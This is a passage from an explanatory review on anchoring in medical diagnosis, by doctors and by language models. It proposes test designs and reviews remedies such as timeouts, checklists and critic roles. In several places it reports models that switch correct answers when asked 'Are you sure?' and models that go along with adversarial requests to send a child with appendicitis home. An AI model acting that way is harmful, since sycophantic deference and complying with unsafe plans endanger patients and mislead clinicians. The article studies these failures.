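### Cognitive forcing strategies

A cognitive forcing strategy tries to supply that missing point by requiring a check before the doctor can go on. Ely and colleagues compare it to a cash machine that won't release the money until the customer has taken back the card. For example, a doctor might adopt a rule not to send anyone home with a diagnosis of chest muscle pain before considering a heart attack. According to *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* (2026), Croskerry proposed such rules at three levels, from universal rules to rules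 about the known pitfalls of a single disease.

It's hard to check whether a doctor has followed a rule about thinking, because a doctor can say that a heart attack is unlikely without seriously considering it.

Trials of training to counter bias have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about biases and how to counter them. They then diagnosed written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children more accurately than colleagues without the training. But Sherbino found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Jenkins's training dealt with diagnosing one disorder, so it may have taught participants useful things about that disorder as well as about bias.

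In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a more general tool, a checklist called SLOW. Participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, solved ten written cases. After each case, one group had to complete an online form that prompted them to ask whether they were sure, look again at the data and consider what was lacking, consider the opposite, and think of the worst case. The control group did not use the form.

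The group that used SLOW solved 2.8 cases on average, and the control group solved 3.1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for an improvement of 10 percentage points, or one case in ten, and the result makes a benefit that large unlikely. But this is only one trial with 76 participants, and about three quarters of the 300 people who began it gave unusable or incomplete answers.

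Participants who used SLOW took 1,472 seconds on average, compared with 1,359 for the others, which was not a significant difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some clicked through the tool's questions. In a separate part of the study, they watched 20 students and doctors think aloud, 15 of them with the tool. These participants liked it, although the study did not find that it made diagnoses more accurate. Considering the opposite led some to make safer plans even when they kept a wrong diagnosis. Most people rarely changed an answer once they had given it.

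### Structured reflection

In structured reflection, the doctor compares diagnoses finding by finding. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected if it were true but are absent. The doctor then names the alternatives, does the same for each, and only then ranks the diagnoses.

Applied to the patient with tearing chest pain, the result might look like this:

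| | Heart attack | Torn aorta |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Age, sweating, severe chest pain | Sudden tearing pain that goes through to the back, unequal arm pressures |
| Speaks against it | Tearing pain, unequal arm pressures | Nothing so far |
| Expected, but not yet checked | Changes on the ECG | A tear visible on a CT scan |

The exercise makes it harder to explain a finding away, because the doctor also has to consider, in the next column, how well the other diagnosis would explain it. This comparison is an informal likelihood ratio.

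Mamede and colleagues tested structured reflection in 2010 with 36 trainees in internal medicine. Second-year trainees who had recently worked on a case of one disease tended to misdiagnose similar cases as that disease. Reflecting on the cases this way improved their accuracy.

An unstructured second look seems to do much less. In a 2015 study, Monteiro and colleagues let trainees return to cases they had already diagnosed, but the trainees changed few answers and became hardly more accurate. In the chest-pain experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues, none of the 52 physicians who went back through the case with the interviewer changed their diagnosis. They had reviewed all the information they had requested, but nobody had asked them to set out how well the other diagnosis would explain it.

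Reviews that compare the methods also favour reflection, though the benefits are modest. In 2016, Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful intervention they reviewed. A 2022 meta-analysis by Staal and colleagues found that tools to support doctors' reasoning, including checklists and reflection, improved accuracy slightly on average. Most of this research used written cases, and many of the participants were students or trainees, so the effect on real patients is less certain.

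### What seems to make a difference

The trials fit the idea that specific help works better than a general warning, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. SLOW and Sherbino's training were general and didn't improve accuracy, while Jenkins's training, which covered one disorder, did. Structured reflection provides no medical facts, but it makes doctors apply what they know to particular findings and alternatives.

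Giving doctors the names of other diseases isn't enough, as the trial of symptom lists showed. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes three experiments in which physicians received suggested diagnoses early in a case. The suggestions produced no significant improvement over a control group. A list that included the diagnosis already most likely may even have reassured the physicians that they were right.

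The physicians' initial certainty mattered far more in those experiments. Those who were more certain asked for less information, judged new information less fairly and changed their diagnosis less often. Some of that is reasonable, since a doctor with good grounds for a diagnosis should need strong evidence to drop it. But this is a problem for any method that relies on doctors to notice when they need help. Ely and colleagues point out that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so doctors who use a checklist only when they feel unsure will skip it in some cases where they are wrong.

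A better trigger would be an event that doesn't depend on how the doctor feels. Ely and colleagues suggest pausing when a patient fails to respond to treatment or returns to the emergency department with the same problem. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* makes the same proposal for patients whose supposed asthma doesn't improve. The review argues that the doctor should then ask whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug. Neither source tested whether such triggers reduce errors. In Newman-Toker's patient with the brain tumour, the masses that kept growing on the scans would have been a trigger. A rule based only on whether he felt better would have left the wrong diagnosis in place, because he improved on steroids.

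## How to build a test that isolates anchoring

To find out whether a timeout or structured reflection would help a model, researchers need a test in which anchoring, and not some other failure, causes the wrong answers. Research on doctors also has trouble separating anchoring from other errors. In the experiment that Martínez and Martínez criticise, nobody recorded what the physicians suspected before the patient suggested a diagnosis, so the result could reflect either anchoring or confirmation bias.

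### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment that varies which cue physicians see and whether they write down possible diagnoses before or after seeing it. The cue is either medically meaningless, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or medically meaningful, such as a patient's own theory. A control group gets no cue. Even the meaningless number could anchor a judgement, but only the meaningful cue should trigger confirmation bias, which requires a hypothesis to confirm. The researchers would also record which tests the physicians order, because ordering only tests that could support the suggested disease is direct evidence of confirmation bias.

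The meaningless cue, being the 47th patient, can't anchor a choice between a heart attack and a torn aorta, because a number can only anchor a numerical answer. Researchers would have to ask for the probability of a heart attack as a percentage and compare the answers given after a low cue (the 12th patient) and a high one (the 88th).

Tests of numerical anchoring in models already make this kind of comparison. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions along with a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low, and calculated an anchoring index:

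index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For a true value of 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, so estimates of 120 and 80 give an index of 0.5. Jhang presented each number as coming from either a random-number generator or a reliable source. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, likewise separates irrelevant anchors from plausible ones.

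The result depends heavily on whether the model has other information about the quantity being estimated. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the median index for the open model gpt-oss-120B was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Following the anchor may be sensible when it is the only information available. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models resist anchors better when they are more confident, whether or not their answers are right. A model could therefore resist numerical anchors and still repeat a wrong diagnosis that it gave with high confidence.

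When a model makes a diagnosis, the two biases differ in how its belief changes over the conversation. The table shows the odds of a heart attack against a torn aorta for an ideal reasoner and two hypothetical models.

| Evidence so far | Ideal reasoner | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Tearing back pain added | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
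| Unequal arm pressures added | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |

Both models end with the same wrong diagnosis and the same confidence in it. Model A gives the first message too much weight but then divides the odds by 10 and by 8, as it should. In Martínez and Martínez's terms, it anchors. Model B starts correctly but divides by only 2 for the back pain, which could reflect either confirmation bias or a tendency to underreact to all new evidence. Adding a finding that supports a heart attack would distinguish these two explanations, because only a model with confirmation bias would give that finding its full weight or more.

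### Seven versions of the chest-pain case

The case needs a change so that its findings can come in any order. The opening now says only that a 62-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain. The misleading finding is that he had a heart attack six years ago and is pale and sweating. The other two findings are still the tearing back pain and the unequal arm pressures. If the opening and the misleading finding together put the odds at 20 to 1 for a heart attack, a torn aorta is still the right final diagnosis in every order.

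| Version | What the model sees | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All findings in one ordinary paragraph | Lack of knowledge |
| Joined | The three messages pasted into one, unchanged | Information lost in dividing the case |
| Misleading first | Three messages, with a reply after each | None (the main condition) |
| Misleading last | The same findings, with the misleading one at the end | Recency |
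| Replies removed | As in "misleading first", with "Acknowledged" in place of each earlier reply | Difficulty with divided cases in general |
| Neutral filler | As in "misleading first", with irrelevant text of equal length in place of each earlier reply | Length |
| Opinion only | All findings, then a colleague's wrong opinion | Sycophancy |

A model can pass the complete version despite a gap in its knowledge, for example if it relies on the back pain and can't interpret unequal arm pressures.

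Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found a gap of this kind. They gave seven models records of experiments on simulated gene networks, each with a hidden fault. When the record included the results expected from each of two possible faults, the models chose the right fault in 88 to 100 percent of cases. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, they chose correctly in 51 to 74 percent. The equivalent check for the chest-pain case is to ask the model, in a new conversation, how common unequal arm pressures are with each disease.

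If the model passes the complete version but fails the joined version, cutting the text into pieces has removed or obscured something. If it passes both and fails only when the findings arrive over several turns, it may still have lost track of a finding. Researchers can check this by copying the conversation and asking the model in the copy to list the findings.

Putting the misleading finding first should help a model that favours the latest message and hurt one that anchors. Equal scores in the two orders are harder to interpret, because the two tendencies may cancel out. Running the joined version in both orders shows how much order matters when the model has written no earlier replies.

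*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced every earlier reply in sharded conversations with "Acknowledged", had the same model write the last reply again, and compared the scores in 2,973 pairs. Replacing the replies also shortens the context, so the paper tests the effect of length separately. In the chest-pain test, the filler version controls for length.

Only the last version contains an opinion, so it measures deference separately. That version needs a control in which the clinician merely asks again. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" was often enough to make Claude switch from its recommended price to the suggested one, even when the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously.

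### Scoring the results

A single patient case shows very little, so suppose researchers write 100 cases with the same structure and run each version once. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Version | Right diagnosis | Misleading diagnosis | Another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Joined | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Misleading first | 62 | 30 | 8 |
| Misleading last | 80 | 12 | 8 |
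| Replies removed | 80 | 13 | 7 |
| Neutral filler | 78 | 14 | 8 |

The first measure is the order effect:

order effect = accuracy with misleading finding last − accuracy with misleading finding first

Here it is 80 − 62, or 18 percentage points. The second measure is the increase in first-reading errors, meaning wrong final answers that match the misleading diagnosis, when the model can see its own replies:

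reply effect = first-reading errors with replies visible − first-reading errors with filler

This comes to 30 − 14, or 16 points. Length explains almost none of it, since the model made 14 such errors with filler and 13 with the short placeholder. The model's replies explain only part of the total loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 26 points lower in the main condition than in the joined version, but it was already 10 points lower with filler, so something else about receiving the case in pieces must have caused those 10 points.

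The same 100 cases appear in both versions, so the uncertainty depends on the cases where the results differ. Suppose the pairs look like this:

| | First-reading error with filler | No such error with filler |
|---|---|---|
| First-reading error with replies visible | 11 | 19 |
| No such error with replies visible | 3 | 67 |

With *b* = 19, *c* = 3 and *n* = 100, the standard error of the difference is

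√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(22 − 2.56) / 100 ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 16 ± 8.6, which runs from about 7 to 25 points. Treating the two versions as separate samples would give a wider interval, from about 5 to 27, because it would ignore the fact that some cases are hard in both.

Running each of 100 cases ten times would reduce the noise, but it would be less informative than running 1,000 different cases. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, collected 185,271 valid scores but used only 20 texts. They calculated their intervals by resampling the texts, because rerunning the same text gives little information about how the model would treat a new one.

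The last measure sets justified revisions against unjustified ones, following the idea of correction selectivity:

revision balance = share of wrong first readings corrected after new evidence − share of right diagnoses abandoned after an opinion alone

Suppose the model's first reply named the misleading diagnosis in 80 of the cases, and it corrected 48 of them (60 percent) by the end. In the opinion version, it began with 90 right diagnoses and abandoned 27 (30 percent). The balance, the first rate minus the second, is 30 points. If the model also abandons 9 of the 90 when the clinician only asks again, the opinion accounts for 20 points of the 30 percent abandonment rate. An instruction to reconsider that raised justified revisions to 75 percent and unjustified ones to 50 percent would reduce the balance to 25 points, even though the model corrected more of its mistakes.

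### Reading beliefs without changing the conversation

Final diagnoses can't tell Model A from Model B, so researchers also need the model's belief after each turn. If *b*ₜ is the probability it gives to a heart attack after turn *t*, the odds are *o*ₜ = *b*ₜ / (1 − *b*ₜ), and the weight it has given to the latest finding against a heart attack is

*w*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ / *o*ₜ

For Model B, the back pain has a weight of 20 / 10 = 2, but the weight should be 10. The measure is unreliable near certainty because a change from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the odds.

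Asking for the probability during the conversation would alter the test, because the model would then reread its answer along with its other earlier replies. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this by pausing the conversation at set breakpoints and asking about the model's belief outside the dialogue. The conversation then continues without the question or the answer in it.

Moore and colleagues used the method on a simulated child who developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection, with GPT-4o playing the specialists she visited. For about the first ten visits, its answers as the pediatrician expressed scepticism that an infection had triggered the illness. When asked instead for a list of diagnoses, GPT-4o in the same role named PANS, a syndrome of sudden psychiatric symptoms, at the second visit. By the tenth, it named PANDAS, the form linked to streptococcal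 infection.

PANS doesn't by definition require an infection, so the early answers are compatible, but those at the tenth visit are not. Moore and colleagues suggest that the first question kept the model in the role of a cautious pediatrician, while the second led it to drop the role. Whether or not that explanation is right, a probe can influence the belief it is meant to measure even if it leaves the conversation unchanged.

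They also changed the order of the specialists and found that the pediatrician's final belief changed with it. This was not a pure order effect, because a specialist could see test results only if somebody had already ordered the tests. In the chest-pain test, every order ends with the same findings.

The answer format also matters. In one of Jhang's experiments, four models answered probability problems with known solutions. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they gave a single number, 10.5 when they gave several weighted estimates and 0.8 when they worked through the arithmetic first. Researchers should therefore use the same question after every turn and in every version. It should probably ask for a single number, because a model that works through the arithmetic may produce an estimate it didn't use in its diagnosis.

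A test can also infer belief from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does for six open models. This avoids relying on the model's self-reports, but those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

### Filler is not always neutral

The filler version assumes that irrelevant text affects a model only through its length. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Is Length Really A Liability?*. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, talk about related topics, talk about made-up things, or attempts to suggest the wrong answer.

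Longer conversations often helped. Phi-4-mini's odds of answering correctly rather than incorrectly rose with length for all four kinds of filler. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as misleading conversations grew longer, and it said "I don't know" less often. With procedural confirmations, it started worse but had improved by 21 turns. The misleading conversations presumably contained more misleading messages as they grew, so length alone can't explain their effect.

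Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. DeepSeek-7B answered only 14 percent of questions correctly when they were asked on their own and said "I don't know" to 42 percent, so it had plenty of room to improve. Although these models are small and old, and the study didn't replace a model's own replies with filler, the results show that a single kind of filler can be misleading. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, two harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy. A careful test would use at least two unrelated kinds of filler and check that they give similar results.

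### Simulated users and model judges

A fixed script gives every model the same messages, whereas a model playing the clinician can leak information or reveal it in a different order each time. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) uses separate models to play the patient and the doctor, and a third to write a message meant to influence the diagnosis. The third model has the right answer, so its wording could hint at it. With a script, though, a good question from the model being tested gets no direct answer, so the test can't measure whether asking would have prevented the mistake.

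Model judges can anchor too. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score the same texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had received a low score before. They chose the earlier scores at random. Seven of the models gave lower average scores with the note, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because the judges could not know that the earlier scores were random, but it would still distort a test. In a follow-up experiment, a warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect.

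A second experiment used classification tasks with human labels. An earlier wrong label prevented 48 percent of the corrections that a judge would otherwise have made, and turned 10 percent of its correct judgements into errors.

A judge that reads the whole chest-pain conversation would see "heart attack" in several earlier replies and might be influenced by them. The judge should see only the final diagnosis and the correct one, not the conversation, the name of the version or any earlier score. If the model chooses its final diagnosis from a fixed list, no judge is needed.

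### Choosing the cases

Researchers often test a remedy on cases that a model has already failed, which makes the remedy look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving each of 100 cases, whichever version of the case it sees. It fails about 30 in one run, and the researchers keep these as their hard set. When they then try a remedy that does nothing, the model solves about 21 of the 30, so accuracy appears to have risen from 0 to 70 percent.

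The same mistake can exaggerate anchoring. If researchers keep only the 70 cases that the model solved in the complete version, its score there is automatically 100 percent. It would score about 70 percent in every other version, which would look like a loss of 30 points. Researchers can avoid the mistake by choosing the cases with one set of runs and measuring the results with another, including new runs of the complete version and of the model without the remedy.

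Cases written to be difficult don't have this statistical problem, but they can't show how common anchoring is in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues kept their 30 hand-made difficult tasks separate from their main set.

The set also needs cases in which the first diagnosis is right, so that a model can't do well by always abandoning it. Some of the later messages in these cases should contain findings that favour neither disease, such as anxiety. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that fitted two possible faults about equally well. The models recognised only 30 to 53 percent of these as uninformative. When they started with a hypothesis, they changed it without good reason in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

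### What the published tests leave out

The main published tests each include only some of these comparisons. Laban and colleagues let the simulated user choose the order of the pieces and left the model's replies in the context. MINT prevented early answers only by also withholding the question. Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's answer and then gave the model advice rather than new evidence.

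The two message orders that Lin and colleagues compared can't by themselves separate the effect of a message's position from the effect of the model's replies. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, the model always sees its earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* removes those replies, but the later messages in sharded conversations mostly supply missing details rather than evidence against a diagnosis. None of these tests combines contrary evidence, hidden replies and a wrong opinion on the same cases, so they can't show how much of one model's loss comes from anchoring and how much from deference.

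## Timeouts, checklists and second readers for models

Each of the main clinical methods for reopening a diagnosis has a rough equivalent for a model, either as an instruction in the prompt or as a separate role.

| Method in medicine | Equivalent for a model | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic timeout | An instruction to set aside earlier assumptions and start again | After new evidence arrives |
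| Checklist | Questions that the model has to settle | Before it answers |
| Structured reflection | A list of the evidence for and against each candidate | While it compares diagnoses |
| Second opinion | A separate critic, or another model that reads the case | Before a diagnosis becomes final |

In 2024, BiasMedQA added misleading statements to medical exam questions and tried warning models about bias. The same year, Ke and colleagues had several copies of GPT-4 discuss cases that doctors had misdiagnosed. Later studies are more detailed, but few check whether a remedy also makes models abandon correct answers.

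### Starting again

In the chest-pain case, the software could add a timeout like this one after the clinician reports the arm pressures:

> Pause before you answer. Set aside every diagnosis given so far in this conversation, including your own. List only what people have observed about the patient. Then work out what could explain that list, and what would be most dangerous to miss. Return to your earlier diagnosis only if the list supports it better than the alternatives.

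The last sentence is a safeguard, since an instruction simply to drop the first diagnosis would apply equally to correct ones.

No study published since mid-2025 seems to have tested a diagnostic timeout on a language model directly. The closest is a "rollback" experiment by Lin and colleagues. After the user clarified an ambiguous request, the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the average contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero.

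The gain in success could easily be due to chance. The percentages fit 40 trials per condition, which would mean 11 successes instead of 7, and the supplementary experiments together had only 200 trials. Nearly three quarters of the answers still failed after rollback, although the judge found no trace of the old reading in them. Lin and colleagues present the result as a check on their explanation of the error and don't claim such a prompt solves the problem.

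The clarification in these tasks always ruled out an earlier reading, so discarding assumptions was always right. The models never received the same instruction after a message that confirmed the first reading or had no bearing on it, so the experiment can't show how often rollback would make a model drop a correct reading.

### Asking before answering

A checklist for chest pain might require the model to find out where the pain spreads, whether the blood pressure is equal in both arms and what the most dangerous explanation is. The published tests use more general instructions. Lin and colleagues compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request. In the two-phase policy, the model settles the open questions before writing the whole answer from the clarified request.

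| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0.00 |

A model that lists its assumptions still acts on them, which may be why that policy helped so little. Even the large differences are uncertain, because each policy may have had only about ten trials (27.3 percent is 3 out of 11). In a separate experiment, a model that answered directly committed to a wrong reading in 42.5 percent of cases, while a model told to ask when uncertain asked every time and never committed to a wrong reading. But every request was ambiguous, so a model that asked about everything would also get a perfect score.

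Handler and colleagues did check for excessive caution. Their safety prompt told five models to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context, direct possible emergencies to care and refuse unsafe requests. The table shows how often the models gave an inappropriate answer without and with the prompt. Its columns cover, in order, MedQA questions whose correct option the researchers had deleted, 861 ordinary health questions, and 191 requests that physicians wrote to lure models into unsafe advice.

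| Model | Correct option deleted | Health questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt had little downside for most of the models. On multiple-choice questions that still had a correct option, four of the five lost an average of 1.0 percentage point of accuracy. Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost more on these unaltered ones. When a health question contained enough information for a direct answer, the models asked for more or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5 percent of cases, with or without the prompt. Caution had a larger downside in Safe-Psych, where Presacan and colleagues found that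 models allowed to abstain missed many diagnoses that the notes supported.

In many of the remaining failures, the model had the information it needed. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and three classic signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same reply. A checklist for such cases would have to cover whether the plan fits the diagnosis, as well as whether anything is missing. These tests all measure how readily a model answers, and a prompt that delays answers won't necessarily help a model revise one.

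### Keeping a record of the problem

A model could also keep notes on its current understanding of the task, so that it has something specific to revise when it is corrected. Lin and colleagues compared the ordinary conversation history with three alternatives: a running summary, a ledger that records a single current interpretation of the task, and chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.

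| Method | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.3% | 0.182 |

None of them reduced contamination, and the summary and the ledger increased it. If a ledger has one line for the purpose of a memo, the model has to write "board meeting" or "postmortem" there before the user has said which. Summaries can also settle a question before the user has, though less visibly. In a separate check, 62.5 percent of them presented an open question as settled. But only 5 percent contained the wrong reading, which may be why summaries could still improve the success rate.

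Asking models for multiple hypotheses did not solve the problem, and the average contamination score rose to 1.029. Some of that increase may come from the measure itself, because an answer that mentions several hypotheses necessarily contains traces of the wrong one. As the number of hypotheses rose from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7 to 19.1 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6 to 5.0 percent. Both models did poorly even with a single hypothesis, so the format itself may have hurt their performance.

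Chain-of-thought hardly improved success and rarely made the error visible, since the reasoning committed to a wrong reading in only 7.5 percent of cases. Thinking mode had helped Qwen3-32B far more in DERELAB, where each new fact had a definite logical bearing on one claim, whereas an ambiguous memo gives the model no such rule to apply.

### Warnings and worked examples

Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts on their simulated patients with mistaken self-diagnoses. In the first, they told the model to look for bias in what the patient said. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points but lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini by 2.5. In the second, they told the model to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding. This resembles the first step of a timeout, but it lowered the accuracy of four of the six models, by up to 7.0 points.

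The third prompt, which told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects and didn't mention bias, was the only one that helped every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily distinguish a biased description from a reasonable one, because both contain plausible symptoms. They report the prompts' effects only for patients whose theory was wrong, so a prompt could have raised accuracy in those cases by making the model distrust patients generally. Setting the temperature to zero didn't consistently help, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by another 13.3 points.

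Elaborate prompts can also help with one part of a case and harm another. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested MedPrompt on 36 teaching cases with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. MedPrompt shows the model similar cases with worked reasoning, then asks the new question several times with the options in different orders and combines the answers. With MedPrompt, GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8 to 50.7 percent, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1 to 56.0 percent.

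Only a few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant. The score is the share of correct options that the model selected, so a model can also raise it by selecting more options. MedPrompt isn't designed to counter anchoring. Still, the fall in GPT-4o's second score is a reason for caution about any remedy that adds long instructions, because a model that lists fewer of the right diagnoses has fewer to return to later. Chai and Zomorrodi suspect that long prompts distract the model from the details of the case.

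### Listing evidence for and against

*MedEinst* includes a remedy that closely resembles structured reflection. Chen and colleagues call it ECR-Agent, and it works in four steps:

1. The model lists the diagnoses that come to mind. Separately, it summarises the case without a diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the candidates.
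3. For each candidate, it asks what else should be true of the patient, and rereads the case for anything expected but not yet found.
4. It scores the candidates, looks up similar solved cases and makes a final diagnosis.

The score for a diagnosis *d* is

*S*(*d*) = *w*ₘ × matching findings − *w*꜀ × conflicting findings − *w*ₛ × expected findings that are missing

where the *w*s are weights that the designers choose. With all the weights set to 1, the earlier reflection table for the chest pain gives a heart attack 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 points and a torn aorta 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. The torn aorta wins, but the formula counts sweating as heavily as unequal arm pressures, whereas a likelihood ratio would give them very different weights. It also penalises a diagnosis when nobody has yet done the test that would confirm it. Early in a conversation, that could count against almost any diagnosis.

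Chen and colleagues built the agent on Qwen3-32B and gave it experience by running it on labelled training cases. GPT-5 corrected the agent's reasoning on each case until the agent reached the right diagnosis or had failed three times. The agent kept the successful reasoning and what it had learned about each disease.

| System | Control correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
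| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| With structured reasoning | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
| With reasoning and experience | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

The full agent diagnosed cases much more accurately, but the evidence that it relied less on familiar patterns is weaker. The trap rate fell from 43.5 to 33.8 percent, but it covers only the pairs whose control case the model solved, and those rose from 40.3 to 69.5 percent of all pairs. Multiplying the two figures shows that the share of all pairs in which the model solved the control case and then wrongly repeated the diagnosis rose from 17.5 to 23.5 percent.

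The experience came from the same source as the test cases and covered the same 49 diseases. It may therefore have worked mainly by teaching the model about those diseases, as Norman would recommend for doctors. Control accuracy rose, so the agent gained more correct diagnoses than it lost, but the totals don't show how many it lost.

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, test the evidence by changing it. A model playing several specialists starts from three possible diagnoses. Each specialist deletes, reverses or alters findings in the case and checks how the model's confidence changes. The specialists then discuss the results until at least three quarters of them agree, and if they can't, a judge decides. The measure of a finding's importance is

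gap = | P(diagnosis given the original case) − P(diagnosis given the edited case) |

The two diagnoses in the formula can differ. Suppose the model gives a torn aorta a probability of 0.80, then switches to a heart attack at 0.75 when the case is edited to make the arm pressures equal. The gap is only 0.05, even though the arm pressures decided the diagnosis. The system therefore also looks for edits that change the diagnosis.

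The method had the highest average accuracy for all seven models. The improvement over ordinary step-by-step prompting was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 13.2 percent, and only 2.2 percent for m1, a medical model. Without the edited cases, Llama's accuracy fell from 43.3 to 23.3 percent, but that comparison used only 30 cases. You et al. report that, during discussion, the specialists corrected wrong diagnoses more often than they changed correct ones to wrong ones.

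It is less clear that the method reduced anchoring. Two physicians read 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the new method and one from ordinary prompting, and marked three kinds of error related to anchoring in the study. They found nine of these errors with the new method and ten without it. They preferred the new method's explanations overall and found fewer factual errors in them. The models also received each case all at once, so none had to revise an answer from an earlier turn.

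### A critic inside the same model

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to give the same model another role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and another chooses tests. A third, the challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth runs a checklist. This checklist is narrower than those used in medicine, since it covers only whether the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

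The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the panel had to ask for each finding or test result. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. With OpenAI's o3, accuracy rose only from 78.6 to 81.9 percent, which was not statistically significant, but the cost of testing fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

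Nori and colleagues compared five versions of the panel, which differ in budget, whether they can order tests, and whether several panels work in parallel. All five keep the challenger and the checklist, so the comparison can't show what either role contributes. The plain models had only a minimal prompt, so any detailed instructions might have produced some of the gain.

The evidence on anchoring comes from reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got it right. Its success in this example came from the role that lists diagnoses, which raised the possibility of a poison in the first round, before the panel had a leading diagnosis to challenge. Every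 patient in the set had a notable illness, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the panel would find disease in people with nothing seriously wrong.

Having several copies of a model discuss a case doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues also ran two such systems with Qwen3-32B, which solved 29.7 and 32.1 percent of the control cases, compared with 40.3 percent for the model alone. The researchers think that discussion reinforced whichever diagnosis was already popular.

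### A reader who comes to the case later

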